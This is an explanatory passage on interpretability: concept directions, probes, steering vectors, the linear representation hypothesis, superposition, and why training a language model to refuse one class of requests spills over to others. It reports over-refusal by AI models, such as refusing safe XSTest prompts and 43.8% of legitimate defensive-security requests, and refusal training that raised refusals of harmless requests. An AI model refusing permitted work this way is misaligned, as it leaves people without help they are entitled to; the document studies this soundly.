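# How language models represent concepts, and why training them to refuse one thing affects others

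## What is a concept direction, and what is targeted refusal training?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests and answer the rest. Requests of the two kinds can have nearly the same wording. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a computer program, while "How do I kill a person?" has a violent purpose. To refuse only the second, a model has to respond to the purpose of the request. Researchers have found that many distinctions of this kind correspond to directions in the space of numbers that a model computes from a text. The directions for different concepts often overlap, so a developer who tries to change one kind of refusal may change others as well.

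The Python example comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech ("killing time"). Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, a historical atrocity or the private details of a fictional character. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as few words as they could. They sorted every reply by hand into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where a model declines and then answers anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A model from the French company Mistral fully refused under 1%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests, so a low refusal rate on safe requests does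 not by itself show that a model can distinguish them from unsafe ones.

Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it has become less common since 2023. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity but also over-refused more.

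### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into a list of numbers that carries general information about the token, whatever the surrounding words. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, attention shifts the representation of "bank" towards a riverbank and away from a financial institution when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby.

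Each part adds its output to the list it received. For one token, leaving out some rescaling steps:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + perceptron output

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream at any layer therefore equals the first list plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other reply, by scoring the tokens that begin an apology higher than the tokens that begin an answer.

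### Directions in numbers

An activation in a current model has thousands of entries. We can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a text has the activation a = (3, 1), the arrow u = (1, 0) stands for "this text is in French", and the arrow v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is about cooking". The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a·u = 3×1 + 1×0 = 3 and a·v = 3×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2.6. Because u and v each have length 1, each dot product measures how far the activation extends in that arrow's direction. The text scores 3 for French and 2.6 for cooking.

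Cosine similarity is the dot product of two arrows divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the arrows, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For u and v it is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. The combinations of u and v fill the whole plane, but in a space of several thousand dimensions, two directions would fill only a two-dimensional slice.

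A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which the presence or strength of a concept varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts this way. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to subtract one average activation from another. A researcher runs a model on many French and English texts, records the activations at one layer, and averages them for each language. If the French average is (4, 2) and the English average is (1, 2), the difference is (3, 0), which points along u. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for requests the model should refuse gives what researchers call a refusal direction.

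This difference-in-means method picks up whatever differs between the groups on average. If the French texts were mostly recipes and the English ones mostly news, the resulting direction would mix language with subject matter. The method also ignores how the points spread within each group. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which two groups overlap considerably along the line between their averages, although a trained classifier can separate them fairly well. This could happen if the groups formed two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side, with one shifted lengthwise. The line between their centres would run mostly along the length of the clouds, so the groups could overlap along that line despite the gap between them.

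A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with a list of learned weights, adds a constant, and classifies the example by whether the total is positive. The weights define a direction, which need not match the difference in means. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it, because that information may not affect later layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing, and that a successful probe may have learned to detect something that was only correlated with the concept in the training examples.

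To make probes more trustworthy, researchers can train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and compare its accuracy with the original. Barez and colleagues describe the gap between the two accuracies as a measure of selectivity. Researchers can also keep the probe simple, because a complex one may work out a property that the model itself never computes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, also discusses this risk.

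To learn whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs. Adding 2u to the example activation gives (5, 1), which raises the French score from 3 to 5. Projecting out removes the activation's component along a direction. In the example, this gives a − (a·u)u = (0, 1), which has a French score of zero. If the model writes more French after steering or less after projecting out, the direction causally influences the language of its output.

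Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in many languages. When the researchers held the direction's strength at ten times its usual maximum, the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge and described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

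Such a result needs a comparison, since a large enough push in any direction might disturb a model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports one for a direction associated with correct answers. The researchers found the direction using 200 questions and tested it on 617 others, comparing the strongest push one way with the strongest push the other way. The learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction and a perpendicular one had effects of −0.8 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that this particular direction matters, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at its answers. Finding no effect would have been harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may hold the same information in a second place and behave as before.

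The numerical example also shows how interventions can have unintended effects. Adding 2u raises the cooking score from 2.6 to 3.8, and projecting out u lowers it to 0.8, although neither intervention targets the cooking direction v. The change in the score along v equals the size of the push along u multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two directions, so adding 2u raises the score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the directions were perpendicular, the cooking score would not change. This kind of overlap, where changing one concept or behaviour changes another, is called entanglement. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn that using several interventions at once can worsen the problem, since one may strengthen or cancel another.

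### How models learn to refuse

Steering affects a model only while someone applies it. Training has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what every layer computes.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in stages, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one common recipe. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies and adjust its weights to make those replies more likely. For a harmful request, the good reply is a refusal. The next stage is preference training, often by a method called direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. A refusal can be the better reply to the violent question but the worse reply to the one about Python. In the last stage,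 reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the same order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) copied the first two stages and reports that they used 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, covering chat, mathematics, instruction-following and much else. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplied 10,957 of the supervised examples, or about 0.5%.

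OpenAI's older training method rewarded a model for refusing or complying correctly, based largely on the intent that a request seemed to express. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this method with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The paper's replacement method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the reply itself for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two grades. A reply with a safety grade of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, but a safe reply that declines the dangerous part and offers a useful alternative can still get a substantial reward. Refusal is then one end of a range of replies, which makes refusals harder to count.

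A blocked request is not always a trained refusal, because a classifier separate from the model may have blocked it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Fable stricter safeguards, including classifiers that can block exchanges about biology or cybersecurity. A developer can adjust these classifiers without changing the model. Retraining the model to refuse one kind of request can also affect how it responds to others, because the same weights process every request.

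### Three aims of targeted refusal training

Targeted refusal training is meant to change whether a model refuses one class of requests without changing its other behavior. The developer may want to add a refusal, remove one, or reduce over-refusal, and the behavior that has to stay fixed differs in each case.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests should not make it refuse similar harmless ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several open models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages. They replaced the harmful words in each request with harmless ones to make matched pairs with the same phrasing. In a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, supervised training cut compliance with harmful test requests from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised refusals of their harmless counterparts from 2.7% to 28.4%. Preference training then lowered those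 refusals to 19.8%, still about seven times the starting level. In Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, the same two stages reduced both compliance with harmful requests, from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of harmless ones, from 10.3% to 6.3%. Some of the measured over-refusal may be justified, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but doubtful labels cannot easily explain why over-refusal rose in Olmo and fell in Apertus on the same test.

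Removing a refusal makes sense when a general rule doesn't fit a particular use. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) observe that medical advice may be unwelcome from a general assistant but essential in a medical chatbot. The chatbot must still refuse other harmful requests, so the researchers want refusals to decrease only for the chosen concept. They check this by tracking refusals in seven areas, including cybersecurity, bias, toxicity and privacy, whichever area they are trying to change.

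Reducing over-refusal means getting a model to answer requests that its developer never meant it to decline, while it still refuses the harmful requests they resemble. *XSTest* used short, artificial questions, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined legitimate work by people who defend computer systems. It found that models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks. Reducing over-refusal is not always clearly distinct from removing a refusal, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same analysis. A developer who decides to permit that analysis has changed the policy as well as corrected a mistake.

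Spillover is a change in behaviour that the training was not aimed at, and an intervention is specific to the degree that it avoids spillover. Measuring either requires tests outside the target, chosen before anyone knows where the side effects will appear. The categories in those tests come from people and their policies, and a model may not represent "cybersecurity" or "medical advice" separately from related concepts. The central question is therefore when a change aimed at one class of requests affects only that class.

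## Are concepts really encoded as linear directions?

Many concepts are close enough to linear that a probe can read them or an added vector can change them. But researchers use "linear representation hypothesis" to mean several claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a method and does not test it.

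### Several claims under one name

The most modest claim is that a linear probe can read a concept from a model's activations. This may depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other. A linear probe can't, because no weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" gives the right colour in all four cases.

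A stronger claim is that adding a vector changes behaviour as intended, which is also true only to a degree. A difference-in-means vector averages the individual differences from many examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when those differences point in similar directions, and that it is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

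Two further claims concern how features combine. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, stated them in 2024 as "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". If the first is true, a piece of feedback in an informal style has an activation containing the "feedback" vector plus the "informal" vector. If the second is true, the length of a vector represents how strongly a feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is present. An ambiguous reference to Monday would add a shorter Monday vector than a clear one. Together they give

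activation = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each x its strength. The sum may draw on more directions than the space has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

Finally, people disagree about how many features the hypothesis covers. In its strong form, every feature a network uses is a linear direction, so one good counterexample refutes it. In its weak form, only some features are. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is harder to handle, because it is almost impossible to refute and because showing that one feature is linear is little evidence that another is. Even features with the same name can differ. One study of "gender" looked at pairs such as king and queen, while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

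### Park and colleagues' definition

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the hypothesis a precise form for concepts with two values, such as male and female. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates their definition. Let h be the activation from which the model predicts the next token. A vector d represents a concept m if two conditions hold for every h and every positive number α:

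P(m | h + αd) > P(m | h)

P(z | h + αd) = P(z | h), for every concept z that is causally separable from m

Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are separable because changing only the gender of "king" gives "queen", and changing only the language gives the French "roi". A concept's vector has to meet two conditions. Adding it must always make the concept more likely, and it must not change the likelihood of any concept that is separable from it.

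The second condition requires the vector to be specific. For example, a vector might make a model refuse ordinary chemistry homework as well as questions about explosives. Those two behaviours can vary separately, so the vector fails the definition even if it reliably produces the refusals the developer wanted.

Park and colleagues distinguished three versions of the hypothesis that concepts are encoded as linear directions: the differences between matched pairs of words lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, or a steering vector can change it. They proved that the three versions fit together under a suitable measure of angles. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found linear representations of gender, English–French translation, plurals and the relation between a country and its capital, but not of the relation between a part and its whole.

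### Why the angle between two directions depends on the coordinates

At its last layer, a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector stored for that token. If we multiplied every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, the two changes would cancel in every dot product. The model would assign the same probabilities to every token, but the angles between the token vectors would generally be different.

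The earlier arrows for French, u = (1, 0), and cooking, v = (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine similarity of 0.6. One choice of A leaves u the same, changes v to (0, 1), and changes the example activation from (3, 1) to (3, 2.6). The text still scores 3 for French and 2.6 for cooking, but the arrows are now perpendicular.

So we can't tell from the model's output whether the two concepts overlap by 0.6 or by zero. To resolve this, Park and colleagues chose coordinates in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call the dot product in those coordinates the causal inner product. It lets the same vector be used for both reading and steering, which unifies the three versions of the hypothesis.

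They reported that separable concepts were close to perpendicular under this measure. But Lee and colleagues later cited findings that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that the stretching step used to choose the coordinates can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. A right angle between two concepts is therefore poor evidence that the model treats them separately.

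Changing the coordinates doesn't remove spillover either. In the new coordinates, the earlier push of 2u becomes (2, 1.2) and takes the activation from (3, 2.6) to (5, 3.8), so the cooking score rises by 1.2, as before. The arrows that read the two concepts are now perpendicular, but the push is not perpendicular to the cooking arrow. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that vectors added to activations and vectors used to read them follow different rules when coordinates change, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The dot product of the push with the cooking arrow determines the spillover, and it is the same in all coordinates.

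How freely a model's internal representations can be transformed without changing its output depends on where they are in the model. Attention compares tokens by taking dot products of two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. In the usual design, one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by a matrix that compensates, and the output stays the same. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary angles measured on queries and keys are not properties of the model. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject angles measured there.

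Park and colleagues' proof also applies only to the last layer, which feeds directly into the token scores. Lee and colleagues warn against using the proof to justify claims about earlier layers. Studies of sentiment and of reducing toxic language found that probing and steering worked best in the middle layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Why training might produce linear directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why concepts would be encoded as directions. They used a simplified model of text in which each concept is either on or off. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word refers to royalty but leaves gender open. The next token, "king" or "queen", settles gender too. The researchers assumed that the token always determines the value of every concept, which guarantees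 that some pairs of tokens differ in exactly one concept.

Their first argument uses contexts that leave the concept open. If f is the vector for the context and g the vector for a token, the model's scoring rule gives

ln [P(king) / P(queen)] = f · (g_king − g_queen)

Suppose the model has learned the same odds of male to female for every such pair of words in every context that doesn't indicate gender. If the odds are 3 to 1, the left side is about 1.1 each time. The difference between "king" and "queen" then has the same dot product with each context vector as the difference between "man" and "woman". The two differences must therefore be identical within the space that the context vectors span, but this argument does not constrain them outside that space.

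The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which they rarely are in real text. For dependent concepts, the researchers showed only that each concept lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

Their second argument concerns gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in the direction that reduces its error. It uses contexts that settle the concept, such as whether a person is male or female. If the person is male, the model should make "queen" far less likely than "king" and "woman" far less likely than "man". If the person is female, it should do the reverse. Each pair of words is therefore the same classification problem.

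Suppose the two context vectors are fixed and only the token vectors change. For any pair of words, each training step adds a multiple of the male context's vector to the difference between their token vectors and subtracts a multiple of the female context's vector. The error never quite reaches zero, so the differences keep growing and their random starting values matter less. Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine similarity between the differences for any two pairs approaches 1.

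The proof leaves out much of what happens in a real model. It uses a simplified error function and only two contexts, whereas real training changes the context vectors along with the token vectors. The researchers partly addressed this with simulations, in which linear representations appeared even when the dependencies between concepts were random. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in Llama 2. The same paper shows that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. Training may therefore favour particular coordinates even though the model's output does not depend on which coordinates are used.

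Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, dropped the requirement that the text reveal every concept exactly. They concluded that a final activation is approximately

A × (logarithms of the probabilities of each combination of concepts, given the text) + b

for some fixed matrix A and vector b. With a single yes-or-no concept, this reduces to the log-odds. Texts that make the concept 50%, 90% and 99% likely would lie at 0, 2.2 and 4.6 along its direction, up to a constant factor and a shift. Here length does measure confidence, as Olah's second claim requires. The result assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities and that its token vectors are sufficiently varied. The approximation also becomes accurate only as the text comes closer to determining the concepts. Like the earlier proofs, it concerns the activation that feeds into the token scores.

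### Days of the week lie on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-known counterexample to the strong form. The researchers looked for features that need more than one dimension. Under their definition, latitude and longitude count as two separate features because they can vary independently. Dog breeds also count as separate features, since a text that activates one breed need not activate the others. The researchers called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it in either of these ways. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position on it limits the point's vertical position, however the circle is rotated.

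They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and inspected the groups. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

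The researchers then tested whether models used the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 about days and 143 about months. GPT-2 also had the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 about days and 10 about months.

For the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's or month's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all the questions. If the model used only the circle, it should now answer as though the question had named that other day or month. In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question that did name it. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer scored 2.58 higher than the original one on average.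 With the circle from the sparse autoencoder, which the researchers had found without these questions, the gap was still 2.01.

When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, no single steering vector can move every day forward by two. Seven equally spaced days are about 51 degrees apart, so the arrow from Monday to Wednesday and the arrow from Thursday to Saturday differ in direction by about 154 degrees, which makes them nearly opposite.

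Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the circle is still linear in a looser sense. It lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and a linear probe with two outputs can recover a position on it. But it conflicts with the idea that each concept has one direction. It is also unclear how common such features are, because the researchers found few others they could interpret.

Later work suggests that the circle does not represent a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if points between days represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times for each day. Adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases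 such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the circle.

The researchers also used prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the weekday circle barely changed the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, along the measured difference between late and early, shifted the prediction by one or two hours. Time of day therefore had something close to its own direction, at 88 degrees to the weekday plane.

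Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation around the circle at constant speed, starting from an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. In ordinary web text, activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. This makes it risky to assume that half of a steering vector produces half of a concept, because an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not correspond to any concept in the model.

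### Positions stored as lengths

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that is not linear even in this looser sense. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, updating a single list of numbers as it goes. The smallest networks, whose lists had 48 or 64 entries, used the magnitude of a vector to record an item's position.

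As a rough picture, suppose a network adds together the vectors for three items, with the first at 100 times its normal length, the second at 10 times and the third at its normal length. The first item is easy to read because it dominates the sum. Reading the third requires working out the first two and subtracting them, which the researchers compared to the layers of an onion. No direction isolates the third item, since every direction also picks up the larger ones.

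Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 entries instead learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their representations were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. The smallest networks learned only length-coding. This result refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weaker evidence about large language models, which have a different design, far more dimensions and a different task.

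### One vector with four effects

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University reports two counterexamples that involve common language models and ordinary steering goals. Both use steering vectors found by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector to make the model more likely to produce the desired kind of reply, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs too much.

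In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model towards only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v steered it towards only the second, and so on. One task was to write a reply that another language model would judge negative in sentiment. If length represented intensity, the four strengths should have produced different amounts of the same behaviour rather than four different behaviours.

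The second experiment added two vectors that each steered well for their own task. The sum steered for an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their features, the replies should have had both properties.

Both results are surprising if one thinks of activations as arrows that stand for concepts, but they are less surprising given how a layer computes. In many models, a unit in the multilayer perceptron adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Write this as max(0, total), and let s be the strength of a steering vector. The combination

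max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1) + max(0, s − 2)

equals 1 when s is 1 and returns to 0 when s reaches 2. Three units are enough to make an effect that appears at one strength and vanishes at a higher one. Shifted copies would peak at strengths of 3, 5 and 7, and each could feed a different behaviour.

A similar calculation works for the sum of two steering vectors. Let s₁ and s₂ be their strengths. The unit max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1) outputs 0 when either vector is present alone at strength 1, and 1 when both are. The model could use this unit to start a third behaviour and cancel the first two. The circuits behind Hewitt's results may be quite different from these toy constructions. The toy constructions still show that a network can read its activations with dot products at every step and respond to a steering vector in a very non-linear way.

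### Are the optimised vectors unnatural?

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can search an enormous number of vectors for one with strange effects, and the model might never produce a similar vector when processing ordinary text. On this view, we learn from the experiments about odd regions of activation space, but little about how models represent concepts.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it. He argues that difference-in-means vectors are no more natural than vectors found by gradient descent, because an average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object. Vectors found by gradient descent also tend to steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exclude the counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to provide one and show that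 it excludes them.

One possible test of whether a steering vector is natural is whether it contains the feature that a sparse autoencoder associates with the same concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla applied this test to 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Ordinary steering vectors would therefore fail this test, as would Hewitt's. Sparse autoencoders may be a poor standard, but in that case the test still can't separate the two kinds of vector.

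Gupta and colleagues' work on weekdays suggests a better test. They checked whether ordinary text ever produces a given activation, and whether small changes to that activation have little effect on later layers, as earlier studies had found for naturally occurring activations. The points between weekdays failed both checks. A researcher could run the same checks on an activation after adding one of Hewitt's vectors at each of its four strengths. If all four results fell far outside the usual range, we would learn little from the experiment about how the model encodes sentiment when it reads a review.

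But this objection would not rescue the claim that steering depends on, which is about what happens when someone changes an activation. Adding a vector usually creates an activation that no text produces, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Steering this way relies on the model's behaviour outside the natural range, where Hewitt's vectors are most troubling. The objection is a much better defence of the claim about how models encode ordinary text.

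The experiments also don't show that most vectors behave this strangely. Hewitt set out to find vectors with these properties, and finding one doesn't show how often the effect of a difference-in-means vector would change with its strength. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity without checking it.

### What "approximately linear" can safely mean

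Almost any smooth function looks linear under enough magnification. If s(h) measures some behaviour of a model with activation h, then for a small enough push ε along a direction d,

s(h + εd) ≈ s(h) + ε × slope

This follows from calculus and would be true even of a network with no concept directions. The claim becomes informative when the slope is similar across many texts and stays similar up to the strengths that people actually use. The weekday circle fails the first condition because a vector's effect depends on the starting day, and Hewitt's first experiment fails the second.

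Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, a place within it, a definition of the feature and a set of test examples. Changing one of these can greatly affect the results. For example, GloVe, an older method that assigns one vector to each word, solved 75% of the analogies in one test by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30% in a larger and more varied test.

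"Approximately linear" can mean that a linear probe accurately reads a concept in new examples of the kind that people care about. When the aim is to change the concept, thephrase can mean that a vector has had a consistent effect across varied texts and a stated range of strengths, with little effect on the other behaviours that researchers measured. Neither implies the other. A developer who has tested a refusal vector at one strength would need to test again before doubling the strength or adding a second vector.

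## Why do the representations of different concepts overlap?

In the earlier example, the directions for French and cooking had a cosine similarity of 0.6 because we chose that value. In a trained model, two concept directions can overlap for several reasons. The model may have more features to store than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features can't all be perpendicular. We can call this packing. Two concepts may also share part of their meaning, as explosives and poisons do because both can injure people. Or the model may respond to both in the same way. A request for a stranger's home address has little to do with a request for malicious software, but if the model refuses both, its activations just before each reply will contain whatever makes an apology likely.

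Each cause should have different side effects when a developer changes one refusal. Packing should produce small effects on unrelated concepts, such as French or cooking. Shared meaning should produce larger effects on related requests. A shared output should affect refusals on every subject, but the model should still recognise those subjects as well as before.

### Packing features into too few dimensions

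The standard account of packing, which researchers call superposition, comes from work at Anthropic and Harvard. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each network compressed a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then reconstructed the original:

h = Wx

reconstruction = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

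Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. To estimate a feature's value, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds a constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training reduced the reconstruction error, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

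Suppose each feature in the pentagon is either 0 or 1. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Let each arrow have a length of about 1.2, so that its squared length is 1.45, and let b be −0.45. If only one feature is active, its reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours' readings are 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0. The other two totals are negative, so they become 0, and the reconstruction is perfect.

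If two features that aren't neighbours are active together, each cancels most of the other. Each has a total of 1.45 × (1 − 0.81) − 0.45 = −0.17, which becomes 0. The absent feature between them has a total of 1.45 × (0.31 + 0.31) − 0.45 = 0.45, so the network's output leaves out both active features and includes an absent one.

Such errors are called interference, and sparsity makes them rare. If each of the five features is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. Elhage and colleagues found that networks without the max(0, …) step never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they could not discard even negative interference.

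*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of network with equally important features, and describes a middle range in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that some must overlap, but still leaves others out. These results come from very small networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

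### How much interference should a large model have?

A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions. If the cosine between any two directions can be anything up to a small fixed limit, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Consider two random arrows of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. We can rotate the coordinates until the first arrow is (1, 0, 0, …), and the cosine is then simply the first entry of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's 4,096 entries add up to 1, so the average square is 1/4,096. A typical cosine is therefore

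1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Now suppose that 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1 while we read another feature. Each changes the reading by about 0.016. Because the signs are random, the changes partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number:

√100 × 1/64 = 10/64 ≈ 0.16

The reading is therefore about 1 for a feature that is present and about 0 for one that is absent, give or take 0.16 in both cases. If we treat a feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5, we will mistake an absent feature for a present one about once in 1,500 cases. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, that would produce about 70 false readings alongside the 100 real ones. With 1,000 active features instead of 100, the interference would be 0.49, and about 16% of absent features would pass the threshold.

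We can use the same cosine to estimate the spillover from steering. Adding a vector of length 10 along one feature would change the reading of each unrelated feature by about 0.16, up or down. Doubling the number of dimensions would reduce these changes by about 30%. Random packing can produce many small side effects, but it doesn't explain why training a model to refuse questions about explosives would affect its answers to questions about fireworks in particular.

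### Features that occur together

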